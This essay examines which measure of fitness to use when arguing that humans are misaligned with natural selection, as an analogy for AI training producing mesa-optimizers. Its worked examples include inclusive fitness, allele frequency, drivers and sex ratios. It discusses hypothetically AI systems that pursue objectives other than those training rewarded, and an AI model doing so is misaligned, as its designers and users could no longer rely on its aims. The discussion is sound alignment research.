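# Choosing a fitness measure for judging human alignment with natural selection

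## The argument from evolution and the four ways to keep score

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common in a population. It happens wherever individuals differ in traits their offspring can inherit, and those with certain traits leave more offspring than those without them. Nobody chooses which traits spread. Over billions of years, this process produced the human brain.

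Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) treat the human brain as a precedent. Like natural selection, training a modern AI system keeps what scores well. A computer repeatedly makes small changes to billions of numbers inside the system, in whichever direction improves the score. These writers argue that if natural selection built minds that care about something other than what selection kept them for, training could do the same. Critics answer that more than eight billion people are alive, so humans have hardly failed by natural selection's standard. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides score humans by different quantities, most of which are called fitness.

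### What "fitness" can mean

Biologists have never agreed on one definition of fitness. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) discusses four major ones ("tautological", Darwinian, Thodayan and inclusive fitness) and treats fitness under each as a measure of how intense selection is. *Fitness as a function* distinguishes organisms' actual reproductive success from their adaptedness, meaning how well their capacities suit their surroundings. An animal killed by lightning before it breeds can be superbly adapted yet have no reproductive success. In the dispute about AI, nearly everyone who mentions fitness means reproductive success.

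An allele is one of the alternative versions of a gene that compete for the same place in the genome. Absolute fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring, or gene copies, that an organism or an allele leaves in the next generation. Relative fitness is absolute fitness divided by the population's average. An organism that leaves three offspring has a relative fitness of 1.5 where the average is two, and of 0.5 where the average is six. A type's share of the next generation equals its present share multiplied by its relative fitness. Its share therefore grows if its relative fitness is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, even if its numbers are growing.

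### The argument, step by step

The argument from evolution has many tellings. Stripped of examples, it goes like this:

1. Natural selection kept and discarded genetic variants by their score on some quantity X, for long enough to build human minds.
2. Those minds pursue other things, Y, and where Y and X come apart they follow Y.
3. Training an AI system is also a process of keeping and discarding by score.
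4. So training an AI system on X need not produce a system that pursues X.

X is the outer objective, the quantity that determines what a training or selection process keeps. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a written dialogue with Jacob Cannell, Tsvi Benson-Tilles uses similar notation to state the core of the argument. He says that a process designed an optimizer by "selecting really hard for X", and the optimizer ended up trying to do Y.

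Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk, made an early version of the point in an essay now in the collection *Read the Sequences*. He asked what agents would be like if they cared purely about inclusive genetic fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce. They would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets hindered reproduction. Women past the menopause would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they became a net drain on the family's resources. Humans are obviously nothing like this, which is the simplest evidence for the second premise.

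Most later writers use the vocabulary from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network's numbers. Sometimes the network it finds is also an optimizer, called a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", as the counterpart of "meta"). Programmers write down the base objective, also called the outer objective, which is the criterion the training algorithm uses to select networks. They don't write down the mesa-objective, which is the criterion the mesa-optimizer uses to select its own outputs.

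The two can differ because training scores only behaviour, not the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that aims at doors and an agent that aims at red things earn the same reward, so training can't distinguish them. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first agent goes to a door and the second to the red objects, each as skilfully as before.

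Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an illustration from another domain. Selection is the base optimizer, brains are mesa-optimizers, and a decision not to have children is a possible example of behaviour that scores very poorly by evolution's objective. They also explain why selection would have produced brains that pursue proxies for reproduction, such as food, mates and company. These went along with reproduction in the ancestral environment, and pursuing them directly took less reasoning and less inborn knowledge than pursuing the spread of genes. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later before it saw any reason to avoid it. Early humans also could not have learned from their senses that DNA existed, so a mind aimed at spreading genes would have needed an inborn model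 of it.

The paper describes evolution's objective in two different ways in neighbouring paragraphs. It first says that selection acts, to a first approximation, on organisms' "inclusive genetic fitness in some environment". A few sentences later, it says that humans fail to value their alleles' frequency in the population. Individual fitness is a property of an organism and frequency is a property of an allele, but the paper doesn't comment on the change. The difference matters little to the paper's case, which rests on arguments about machine learning. A footnote calls the comparison with evolution an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, and says it is not expected to survive intense scrutiny.

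Nate Soares, MIRI's president, put much more weight on the human case. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicted a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities begin to work far outside the settings of its training, but whatever had kept its aims in line with its designers' wishes stops working. He called human evolution the central analogy for this. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, since they could not reason about fitness. Humans can follow that reasoning but still don't act on it. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about fitness.

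Soares explains this by an asymmetry between abilities and aims. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully because they share a common logical structure, so a system that learns to think well in some areas tends to think well in others. Nothing of comparable strength pulls a system's objectives towards those of its designers. In a footnote, Soares observes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not to replace their love of good meals with explicit maximization of fitness. He names the objective throughout as inclusive genetic fitness, which he doesn't define.

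The two main sources of the argument use the same phrase, and one of them also uses a second measure. They reach different conclusions. Hubinger and colleagues say that a mismatch between objectives can happen and that researchers should study it, while Soares says that it will happen by default. Kaj Sotala draws a similar distinction between a weak and a strong form of the argument in the discussion of his essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). In the weak form, an AI's behaviour may drift some unknown distance from what its training rewarded. In the strong form, the human record shows that the drift will by default be catastrophic. The strong form depends more on the choice of measure because it relies on how far humans have drifted.

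### Why the second premise needs a measure

Premise 2 contains a claim about minds, that people pursue Y. Most versions of the argument also include a claim about results, that people therefore do badly on X. Nobody can check either claim without first defining X.

Whether human minds pursue fitness depends on how it is measured. If X is the share of one's own alleles in the next generation, almost nobody pursues it. If X is the long survival of humankind, many people care about it, and some work on it for a living. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares argued that people regularly trade fitness off against other values, and he asked whether parents fundamentally care that their children have genomes. Alex Turner, another AI researcher, replied in a comment that this seemed beside the point and that the discussion suffered because inclusive genetic fitness was underdefined.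 In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answered that people care about friendship, love, family and children, and perhaps even about passing on some of their traits, but hardly about genes as such. That answer holds if the outer objective was about genes.

The claim about results also depends on the measure. A couple who decide against children have no offspring, but their decision makes no visible difference to a species of eight billion. We can also judge either the score itself or the shortfall, which is the gap between that score and the one that was achievable. A couple who raise two children but could have raised eight have replaced themselves, with a shortfall of six.

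Four candidates for X recur in the debate.

- Individual inclusive fitness is an individual's own reproduction plus its effects on relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. A woman who raises two children, and whose help lets her sister raise one more than she otherwise would have, scores 2 + ½ × 1 = 2.5, because the relatedness of full sisters is one half.
- Allele frequency is the share of all copies of a gene in a population that are of one version. It rises when copies of that version multiply faster than copies of its rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population.
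- Lineage survival is whether, or how probably, a line of descent still has living members after a long time. A line of a few hundred that lasts a million years does better on it than a line of a billion that dies out within a century.
- Total population is the number of living members of a species. It leaves out how those members are related and which alleles they carry.

Individual inclusive fitness and allele frequency often change in the same direction, but in sexual species they don't always. A parent with two different alleles of a gene normally passes each to half of its sperm or eggs. A driver is an allele that gets into more than half, and it can spread even if its carriers have somewhat fewer offspring than their neighbours. The net reproduction rate measures growth in total population. It is the average number of daughters per newborn girl, after allowing for deaths before and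 during the childbearing years. At a rate of 1, each generation of women exactly replaces itself. Because the rate is an absolute measure, it doesn't show which alleles are becoming more common relative to others.

### One population, opposite verdicts

A small example shows how much the measures can differ when applied to the same history. It uses asexual organisms, such as bacteria, to keep the arithmetic simple. They copy their whole genomes, so barring mutation, every offspring of an allele's carrier also carries the allele, and drivers cannot arise in the way just described. Suppose a population grows from 1,000 to 2,000 in one generation, with the parents dying and their offspring replacing them, while the number of carriers of a certain allele grows from 100 to 150. The other 900 organisms then leave a total of 1,850 offspring.

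The number of copies of the allele has risen by half, but its share has fallen from 10% to 7.5%. Carriers left an average of 1.5 offspring, while non-carriers left about 2.06 (1,850 ÷ 900). The population's average is 2, so the carriers' relative fitness is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. Multiplying the old share of 10% by 0.75 gives the new share of 7.5%.

The generation did very well by total population, which doubled. The carriers are also doing well so far by lineage survival, since their line is alive and larger than it was, though one generation is a short test of a measure that concerns long spans of time. They are losing by allele frequency. The result for individual inclusive fitness depends on the comparison. If no organism in the example affects the reproduction of its relatives, a carrier's inclusive fitness is just its own number of offspring, 1.5, which is above the 1 needed for replacement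 but below the neighbours' 2.06. Anyone who chooses inclusive fitness therefore still has to say whether the absolute or the relative figure counts.

The disagreement grows over time. If both groups keep their rates for ten generations, the carriers number nearly 5,800, almost 58 times as many as at the start, but they make up less than half of one per cent of a population of about 1.2 million.

Growth on that scale is possible only while the habitat has room for more organisms. Suppose instead that the habitat is full at 2,000 organisms and the ratio between the two groups' rates is unchanged. The 150 carriers then fall to about 112 in the next generation and keep falling, so the allele's count, its share and the prospects of its line all get worse together. Counts and shares can move in opposite directions only while the population's size is changing. Human numbers grew from several million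 before farming to more than eight billion, so the choice of measure matters a great deal for humans.

*Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* proposes that selection targets relative fitness specifically in sexual species, where a gene's effect on the growth of the whole species doesn't count. If so, share may not be the right score for bacteria, which reproduce asexually, and the carriers' falling share would count for less than it seems to.

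### Who judges humans by which measure

Critics of the argument mostly use the broader measures. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, counts copies of the genes that define humans, which rise and fall with the population. Katja Grace (2023), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection*, starts from existence, which she applies to ideas and rocks as well as living things, and asks how long humanity or the important parts of it might last. Benson-Tilles, who defends the argument, uses relative gene frequency. Sotala rejects the question, arguing that selection has no single quantity as its fixed target.

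| Measure | Who uses it | Verdict on humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual inclusive fitness | Hubinger and colleagues; Soares; Yudkowsky | People do not aim at it, and can score very poorly on it |
| Allele frequency | Hubinger and colleagues, in their second wording; Benson-Tilles | People fall far short of what they could reach, often knowingly |
| Lineage survival | Grace, under the wider name of existence | Plausibly a staggering success, with a large risk of ruin |
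| Total population | Cannell, as a count of gene copies | More than 10,000 times the score of a typical great ape species |
| No fixed target | Sotala | No single target for humans to hit or miss |

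## Individual inclusive fitness as the measure

Most people who use the argument from evolution score humans by individual inclusive fitness. This choice has a lot in its favor, because the argument compares what a process selected for with what a mind pursues, and minds belong to individuals. If a human brain could aim at any measure of reproductive success, it would have to be one that a single human can affect. A woman can influence whether she has another child and whether she helps her sister raise one, but she has almost no influence over how common an allele is in her species or whether the species survives.

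Biologists value inclusive fitness for a similar reason. The review *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* contrasts it with neighbour-modulated fitness, which counts an organism's own offspring, including those it owes to help from others. The two measures usually predict the same response to selection. But an organism can control only its inclusive fitness, because that consists of effects it causes.

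### Hamilton's accounting

Until the 1960s, nearly all mathematical models of selection counted only an organism's own offspring, so they could not explain how a trait that lowers its bearer's reproduction could spread. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, began with parental care, the one kind of sacrifice those models could explain. A gene that makes parents look after their young can spread because each child has a half chance of carrying a copy. A full sibling also has a half chance, so in principle a gene for helping siblings could spread the same way.

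Relatedness (r) is the fraction of a relative's genes that we expect to be copies of one's own, inherited from a shared ancestor. It is one half for full siblings, one quarter for half-siblings and one eighth for first cousins. Hamilton credited every effect on reproduction to the individual who caused it. A fraction r of the effect falls on copies of that individual's own genes. The rest falls on other genes in the proportions in which the population already has them, so it can change the speed of selection but not which genes gain. Hamilton called the sum of an individual's effects, each weighted by relatedness, its inclusive fitness.

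Hamilton's rule follows from this. If an act reduces the actor's offspring by c and increases a relative's by b, the actor's inclusive fitness changes by rb − c, so selection favours the act when rb > c. *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (2013) states the rule in this form. Selection therefore favours helping a full sibling only if the sibling gains more than twice as many offspring as the actor loses, and helping a first cousin only if the cousin gains more than eight times as many. Hamilton imagined organisms whose genes strictly determine their behaviour. Each would die to save more than two brothers or more than eight first cousins, but not to save a single relative.

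Suppose Ruth and Helen are full sisters. Ruth has one child. Helen could raise two children unaided, but with Ruth's help she raises four. Ruth's inclusive fitness is 1 + ½ × 2 = 2, the same as that of a woman who has two children and affects nobody else's reproduction. Counting gene copies gives the same answer. On average, a child carries half of its mother's genes and a quarter of its aunt's, so Ruth's child and Helen's two extra children carry the equivalent of ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1 full set of Ruth's genes, as two children of her own would. If Ruth would have had a second child had she not helped, then b is 2, c is 1 and rb equals c, so selection would neither favour nor oppose helping. If her help let Helen raise a third extra child, selection would favour it.

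Hamilton would credit Helen with only two of her four children, because the other two exist because of Ruth and are already included in Ruth's score. Subtracting them prevents double counting, an error that Wild and West (2026) illustrate with full siblings in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*. In a numerical version of that example, an allele makes each carrier give up two offspring so that its siblings can have three more in total. Since siblings often share alleles, a carrier also receives help, worth 1.5 offspring on average. Someone who counts both the help received and the help given, with the help given weighted by one half, gets 1.5 − 2 + 1.5 = 1 and concludes that the allele will spread. Counting each extra offspring once gives 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the allele declines, as a direct calculation of gene frequencies confirms.

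Biologists disagree about how much help to subtract. Hamilton wrote that one should subtract everything due to an individual's social environment. Fromhage and Jennions take him literally in *The Strategic Reference Gene* (2018) and prefer what they call folk inclusive fitness, which counts all of an individual's own offspring. Wild and West reply that biologists subtract only help that departs from the population's average. The difference would be large for humans, since hardly any parent raises a child without help. On the literal reading, a mother of six who could not have managed alone would score close to zero. Wild and West would count all six children if everyone gets about as much help as she did.

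Either way, we can't work out anyone's inclusive fitness from a census. We would need to know how many children a person would have had without unusual help, and how many of her relatives' children exist because of her. It is easier to compare the options open to one person. Ruth's help adds the same two children to Helen's total whether or not Helen decides to have a fifth, so including it doesn't affect which option is better. *The Strategic Reference Gene* shows that Hamilton's measure and the folk measure are certain to rank an individual's options the same way only if the effects of different individuals' actions simply add up. When they do, someone making the argument from evolution can avoid most of these calculations by looking at what people choose.

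### Offers that a fitness maximizer would accept

Soares's 2022 essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* tests people's aims with imagined offers. In one, somebody tells you that your enjoyment of scenery and art is an inefficient way to promote fitness, and offers to replace it with a module that does the same job by reasoning. The module would, for example, lead you to settle in safe places with plenty of food, and it would plan further ahead than your evolved tastes allow. Because having no feeling for art might put off potential mates, Soares adds that the procedure will make you more desirable by exactly enough to compensate. A pure fitness maximizer would accept the offer, but Soares would refuse it. He expects that readers who examine their own reasons for refusing won't find a forecast of how many children they and their kin will have.

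In the other, more extreme offer, you die now and your atoms are used to make an entity that maximizes the inclusive fitness of your genes as effectively as anything made from those atoms could. Someone who cared only about inclusive fitness could hardly get a better offer, but most people would presumably be appalled by it.

Readers may just be reacting to death, or to a stranger who wants to operate on their brains. Soares partly answers this objection by saying he would gladly die and be replaced by something that used his atoms to pursue what he would value on fuller reflection. If so, his objection to being replaced depends on the replacement's purpose. Still, people are predicting their own reactions to situations nobody has faced. Soares also grants that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, since selection would probably have found it already.

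The offers show that fitness is not people's overriding goal, but people may still give it some weight, since someone who valued both fitness and art might also refuse. Soares's basic claim about trade-offs holds even if they do. He distinguishes it from the more controversial claim that the future would go badly if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness.

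Real behaviour supports the same conclusion. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors, that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children, and that birth rates are falling. People compete far harder for promotions and places at prestigious universities than for chances to donate sperm or eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a few people may really care about spreading their genes, but suspect that some of these people mainly enjoy beating rivals and would compete as keenly over children who had no DNA.

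Ordinary family size may be better evidence than the example of tyrants, because it concerns so many people. Symons (1990) observes in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that people in industrial societies typically have far fewer children than they could, and know it. They can see couples with similar means who have very large families, but few want to do the same.

People favour their relatives, roughly as Hamilton's rule predicts. But a woman can love her nephew without treating two extra nephews as a fair exchange for a child of her own. Selection on inclusive fitness may have produced her affection without making her try to maximize that fitness.

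### Wanting fitness, maximizing it and having it

Someone who says that humans fail at inclusive fitness could mean any of three things:

- People do not consciously want it.
- People's behaviour does not maximize it.
- The fitness people actually achieve is low.

The claim about conscious wants is the safest of these but proves the least. Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* that no human had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. The concept is also subtle. Sisters count as one-half related because they are likely to share half of whatever varies between people, even though their genomes are almost identical. But an oak doesn't want fitness either, and nobody takes that as evidence that it reproduces badly. Symons reports that researchers who expected human behaviour to be adaptive strongly denied that people consciously strive for fitness.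 They argued that people do better at it when they are unaware that they are doing it.

Evidence about behaviour therefore has to come from behaviour, and Symons's point about family size is strong evidence of that kind. He also takes from the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby a theoretical reason to doubt that any brain could be a general fitness maximizer. A brain whose only rule was to maximize surviving offspring would be like a chess program whose only instruction was to win. It would have a goal but no way to choose a move. Selection instead produced many mechanisms for particular jobs, such as recognizing faces.

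*Thou Art Godshatter* adds a historical explanation. Brains that learned from rewards, such as the taste of fat, existed for millions of years before brains that could reason about distant consequences. When reasoning evolved, attaching it to the existing rewards was much simpler than rebuilding the whole system around fitness. In principle, a brain could have started with an inborn concept of fitness and a set of strategies for promoting it, but selection can't redesign a working brain all at once, as an engineer could.

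Symons says that fitness maximizing exists neither in the human design nor in the designer, so there is no fitness-maximizing track for behaviour to leave. This supports the claim that people don't pursue fitness, but counts against saying that they have gone astray or failed at an assignment. Sotala later made a related objection to any talk of a target.

The claim about achieved fitness is the weakest. Tooby remarked to Symons that people since the invention of farming can't have been behaving too maladaptively, because there are far more of them than there were before. Population growth is weak evidence about any one person, but it makes it hard to call human reproduction in general a failure without stating what it falls short of.

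One of these claims can be true of a person while another is false. A woman whose religion forbids contraception may raise nine children without thinking about her genes. Her achieved fitness is high, though she doesn't want fitness and may not be maximizing it. A man who wants to spread his genes, and who spends everything he has on fertility treatment and on his nieces and nephews, may still add no copies of his genes to the next generation. Judging these two people only by their results would mislead us about their aims.

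### Expected fitness and the childless individual

One objection to scoring individuals is that many members of any species leave no offspring. Most acorns never become oaks, and nobody concludes that oaks are badly adapted. By the same reasoning, one person's childlessness is not evidence that humans are misaligned with natural selection.

Symons quotes the Oxford biologist Alan Grafen, who defines fitness as the number of offspring that a given design of animal produces on average. On this definition, fitness is an expected value and belongs to a design. Suppose that half the animals of one design leave six offspring and half leave none, while every animal of a rival design leaves two. The first design has a fitness of 3 and will spread at the expense of the second, even though half its bearers leave no offspring. Hamilton found it useful to speak of an individual's inclusive fitness, but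 his mathematics also concerns averages, taken over individuals of the same genetic type.

A defender of the argument can therefore say that results don't matter, and that we should ask what a person could have done and tried to do. Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, applies a similar standard to organisms in general. His ideal organism doesn't know how things will turn out, but it starts with correct probabilities, updates them as it learns more, and takes the action with the best average result. An organism that does all this and still leaves no offspring has made no mistake. A couple who know they could raise five children but stop at two have fallen short by this standard, provided the other three would have increased their inclusive fitness.

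The proviso matters because Hamilton defined fitness by the number of adult offspring, so a parent can sometimes do better by caring for existing children than by having more. Where many children die young, a small family might be best. That is much harder to argue in a country where nearly all children grow up and equally prosperous neighbours are raising six. Helping relatives could also make up for having few children. A childless aunt whose help lets her sister raise three more children has an inclusive fitness of 1.5. But few people who choose to have no children do so in order to have more nephews and nieces.

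I think the reply succeeds, but it makes the claim harder to support. It changes a claim about how well people score into one about what they aim at and how much fitness they knowingly give up. Low birth rates alone are no longer enough, because the claim now needs evidence that people had better options and passed them up.

Expected fitness also depends on the circumstances over which it is averaged. Symons stresses that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past environments in which its bearers outreproduced others. A taste for sugar may have increased fitness when sugar was scarce and may reduce it now. Similarly, the human design may have had high expected fitness for most of its history but have lower expected fitness among people with contraceptives. Anyone who says that humans have low expected fitness has chosen to measure it in an environment with contraceptives.

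### Do organisms act as if they maximize it?

The case so far assumes that selection pushes organisms to maximize inclusive fitness, but biologists disagree about whether it does. In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, Grafen describes a gulf between biologists who take it for granted that selection produces something close to an optimum and those who deny on theoretical grounds that any useful kind of fitness is optimized.

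The optimists' main argument comes from Grafen's 2006 paper. He connects equations for gene frequencies with a formal description of an organism choosing the best available action. Broadly, he finds that selection always changes gene frequencies in the direction of greater inclusive fitness. If a population reaches a state in which no feasible mutation can spread, each member acts as if to maximize its inclusive fitness, even if it has no goals.

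The proof needs some strong assumptions. The effects of different individuals' actions must add together, which they don't when two animals can catch prey that neither could catch alone. Grafen also excludes frequency dependence, where a trait's effect on fitness depends on how common the trait is. For example, cheating may be beneficial among honest partners but not among other cheats. *Formal Darwinism* (2014) argues that under frequency-dependent selection, it is implausible for anything closely related to fitness to reach a maximum.

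In the best-known attack on inclusive fitness theory, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson argued in *Nature* in 2010 that the theory depends on restrictive assumptions and that biologists can do without it. *Beyond classical Hamilton's Rule. State distribution asymmetry and the dynamics of altruism* (2019) cites two papers whose titles convey the tone of the debate that followed. They are Rousset and Lion's 2011 reply, "Much ado about nothing", and Allen and Nowak's 2016 paper, "There is no inclusive fitness at the level of the individual".

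The two sides agree on more than those titles suggest. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that other quantities, such as offspring number, correctly predict gene frequencies in a wider range of models. They defend inclusive fitness as a practical framework for studying how organisms work, a compromise they take from the philosopher Jonathan Birch. Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, re-examined models in which inclusive fitness had not appeared to be maximized. They argue that those models did not use Hamilton's definition, and they recover maximization by adding an assumption about how behaviours mix. Wild and West also argue that the theory can handle effects that don't simply add together, for instance when selection is weak, meaning the variants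 being compared differ only slightly.

Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, distinguish Hamilton's rule, which gives the condition for an allele to spread, from the maximization claim, which concerns what an individual will appear to be trying to achieve. They test the maximization claim with a simple game in which an altruist gives up c so that its partner gains b. Altruism spreads when rb > c, where r measures how much more likely altruists are than selfish individuals to have an altruist as a partner. If a rational player values its own payoff plus r times its partner's, altruism is worth rb − c more to it than selfishness, whatever the partner does. It therefore chooses altruism exactly when selection favours it. A player who cared only about its own payoff would always be selfish, even when selection favours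 altruism.

Even here, inclusive fitness isn't the only goal that fits the behaviour. Okasha and Martens describe a player who makes the same choices but maximises a weighted average of two payoffs: the one it would get if its partner copied its choice, with weight r, and the one it gets given what its partner actually does, with weight 1 − r. They say matters become more complex when payoffs aren't additive. In *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, Paternotte (2020) assesses their approach and notes that social evolution is known for producing states that look worse than they need to be.

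This dispute weakens the argument from evolution less than one might expect. Grafen's conclusion applies to populations in which no feasible mutation can spread. Nobody has shown that modern humans are in such a state, and contraceptives are very new by evolutionary standards. His theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that people today maximize their inclusive fitness, and their failure to do so doesn't refute it. The critics' corrections for combined effects might somewhat change the number of children that maximizes fitness, but they would hardly explain why so many couples stop at two when they know they could raise more.

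The dispute is a reason not to state the first premise too confidently. *Thou Art Godshatter* describes selection within each species as purely obsessed with inclusive genetic fitness. The biologists have established only that selection favours increases in inclusive fitness under certain assumptions, and approximately in many other cases. Both sides check their claims against changes in gene frequencies. This gives anyone who wants to measure what selection kept, without first assuming that effects are additive, a reason to use those frequencies directly.

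## Allele frequency as the measure

The rule for changes in allele frequency is bookkeeping, so it holds whether or not the effects of different organisms' actions add together. Suppose that a share p of all the copies of a gene are of version A. On average, each copy of A leaves w(A) copies of itself in the next generation, while the average for all copies, whatever their version, is w̄. If the gene has N copies in total, the pN copies of A leave pN × w(A) copies, out of N × w̄ altogether. A's new share is therefore

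p′ = p × w(A) ÷ w̄

The fraction w(A) ÷ w̄ is A's relative fitness. N has cancelled out, so the size of the population makes no difference.

Suppose a good harvest doubles everyone's number of offspring. Both w(A) and w̄ double, so p′ stays the same. Any other factor k cancels in the same way, because k × w(A) ÷ (k × w̄) = w(A) ÷ w̄. This holds even if allele A causes the change. If it doubled or halved the number of offspring of every member of the species, carriers and non-carriers alike, it would not gain or lose share by doing so. People who score by allele frequency conclude that selection promotes only alleles that gain share against their rivals.

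Measuring fitness by allele frequency owes most to two books, George Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) and Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). In *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion*, Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues cite both for the point that selection on genes or individuals does not necessarily produce what is best for a population. Yudkowsky's *Evolving to Extinction* gives a common reason for counting alleles. In a sexual species, an allele can become more common because its copies outlast the bodies that carry them, but an individual cannot, because its combination of genes will never appear again.

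Cannell objected, in the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment*, that selection works on individuals, which are complete packages of genes. He is right that a predator eats a whole animal. But sexual reproduction breaks up the packages every generation, and an allele's fate depends on w(A), which is how well it does on average across all the packages it has been part of.

### Genes A and B

Benson-Tilles, commenting on the same post under the name TekhneMakre, rejected Cannell's count of gene copies and said that evolution promotes only genes that increase their relative frequency. He illustrated this with two imaginary genes. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but every copy of A makes every organism in the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects. Benson-Tilles concluded that A spreads to the entire species, even if the species then goes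 extinct, and that B disappears.

We can check this with numbers. Suppose that each organism has one copy of the gene and passes it to all its offspring. A population without A grows by 10% a generation, and carriers leave 5% more offspring than non-carriers. When A's share is p, its harmful effect multiplies everyone's output by 1 − 0.3p. The population as a whole then multiplies each generation by

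1.1 × (1 − 0.3p) × (1 + 0.05p)

The first two factors are the same for carriers and non-carriers, so they cancel out of the rule for A's share. The remaining 5% advantage multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1.05 each generation. For A to go from 1% to 99%, that ratio must rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a 9,801-fold increase that takes about 188 generations. The table shows the results for a population that starts with a million members.

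| Generation | Share of A | Population | Change in the next generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 1 million | +10% |
| 82 | 36% | about 260 million | almost none |
| 140 | 90% | about 1 million | −16% |
| 188 | 99% | about 70 | −19% |

The population starts to shrink once p passes about 0.36. When every organism carries A, the population shrinks by about 19% each generation (1.1 × 0.7 × 1.05 = 0.8085). Nothing in the process reverses the decline, because carriers have more offspring than non-carriers even when only 70 organisms are left.

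Gene B does just as badly in a population that it helps. Suppose B starts at 99%, non-carriers have a 5% advantage, and B multiplies everyone's output by 1 plus 0.3 times its share. If every organism kept B, the population would grow by 43% a generation. But non-carriers get the same benefit and keep their 5% advantage, so B falls to 1% in about 188 generations, and growth falls to about 15.5% when B is gone. *Evolving to Extinction* describes a more extreme case, a "Frodo gene" that makes its carrier die to save the species from extinction. Everyone else's alleles survive along with the species, but the Frodo gene loses a copy. If such threats keep coming, the gene disappears and the species goes extinct soon afterwards.

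Benson-Tilles added that his example relies on a niche of fixed capacity, and that selection comes closer to favouring a higher gene count while a species still has room to grow. He concedes more than he needs to, because in the table A gains share whether the population is growing or shrinking. A fixed capacity only guarantees that an allele's count and its share rise and fall together.

### Sex ratios

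The ratio of boys to girls at birth is real evidence for the same point. In a species whose males do little to raise the young, a few males can father all the offspring, so a population grows faster if most births are female. *Evolving to Extinction* compares a group in which every mother has two sons and two daughters with a group in which every mother has one son and three daughters. The second group has 50% more grandchildren and 125% more great-grandchildren.

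An allele for having mostly daughters resembles gene B, though, and it can't maintain its frequency. Every child has one father and one mother, so males as a group contribute as many genes to the next generation as females do. If there are ten females for every male, the average male has ten times as many offspring as the average female. A mother who bears only sons will then have far more grandchildren than her neighbours, and alleles for bearing sons will spread until the advantage is gone.

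This argument predicts that parents will invest equally in sons and daughters, which usually means equal numbers if each takes the same resources to raise. Most animal species do produce close to equal numbers, including many in which males contribute only sperm. The populations of these species would grow faster if they produced more daughters.

### When the two genetic measures part

Allele frequency and inclusive fitness usually agree, because Hamilton designed inclusive fitness to predict which genes would become more common. For the two to agree reliably, organisms' effects on each other's reproduction must add together, or at least be small. Inheritance must also be fair, meaning that a parent passes each of its two alleles to half of its offspring on average. Anything that gives the parent more offspring then helps both alleles equally.

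A driver breaks this link. Suppose a driver gets into 90% of its carriers' sperm or eggs, but its carriers raise 20% fewer offspring. While the driver is rare, almost every carrier has only one copy. If the average parent has two offspring, a single copy of an ordinary allele passes to one of them on average. A carrier of the driver has only 1.6 offspring, but 90% of them inherit the driver, which makes 1.44 copies. The driver's frequency therefore grows by a factor of about 1.44 each generation, even though its carriers score lower on inclusive fitness.

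With the driver present, a typical gene elsewhere in the carrier's genome gets into half of the 1.6 offspring, so it leaves an average of 0.8 copies instead of one. An allele that stopped the driver and restored the lost fertility would leave 25% more copies than its rival alleles in the same carriers. For this reason, one commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment* predicted that mechanisms to suppress drivers would evolve wherever they easily could. Drivers make it risky to speak of what is good for a creature's genes, because those genes don't all benefit from the same things.

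### Drivers on the sex chromosomes

Drivers are most dangerous on the chromosomes that determine sex. In humans and many other animals, each sperm carries either an X chromosome, which produces a daughter, or a Y chromosome, which produces a son. A Y chromosome that disables all X-bearing sperm gives its carrier only sons, who all inherit it. If its carriers father as many offspring as other males, the driving Y leaves twice as many copies as an ordinary Y.

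Hamilton showed in 1967 that sex-chromosome drivers could lead to extinction. Suppose that every mother has four surviving offspring, that one male in a thousand carries a driving Y, and that the ratio of carriers to other males doubles each generation. After ten generations, about half of all males carry the driver and mothers have one daughter each on average. The number of mothers then falls every generation. The driving Y is still twice as successful as its rival after seventeen generations, when more than 99% of males carry it and there is only about one daughter for every 65 mothers.

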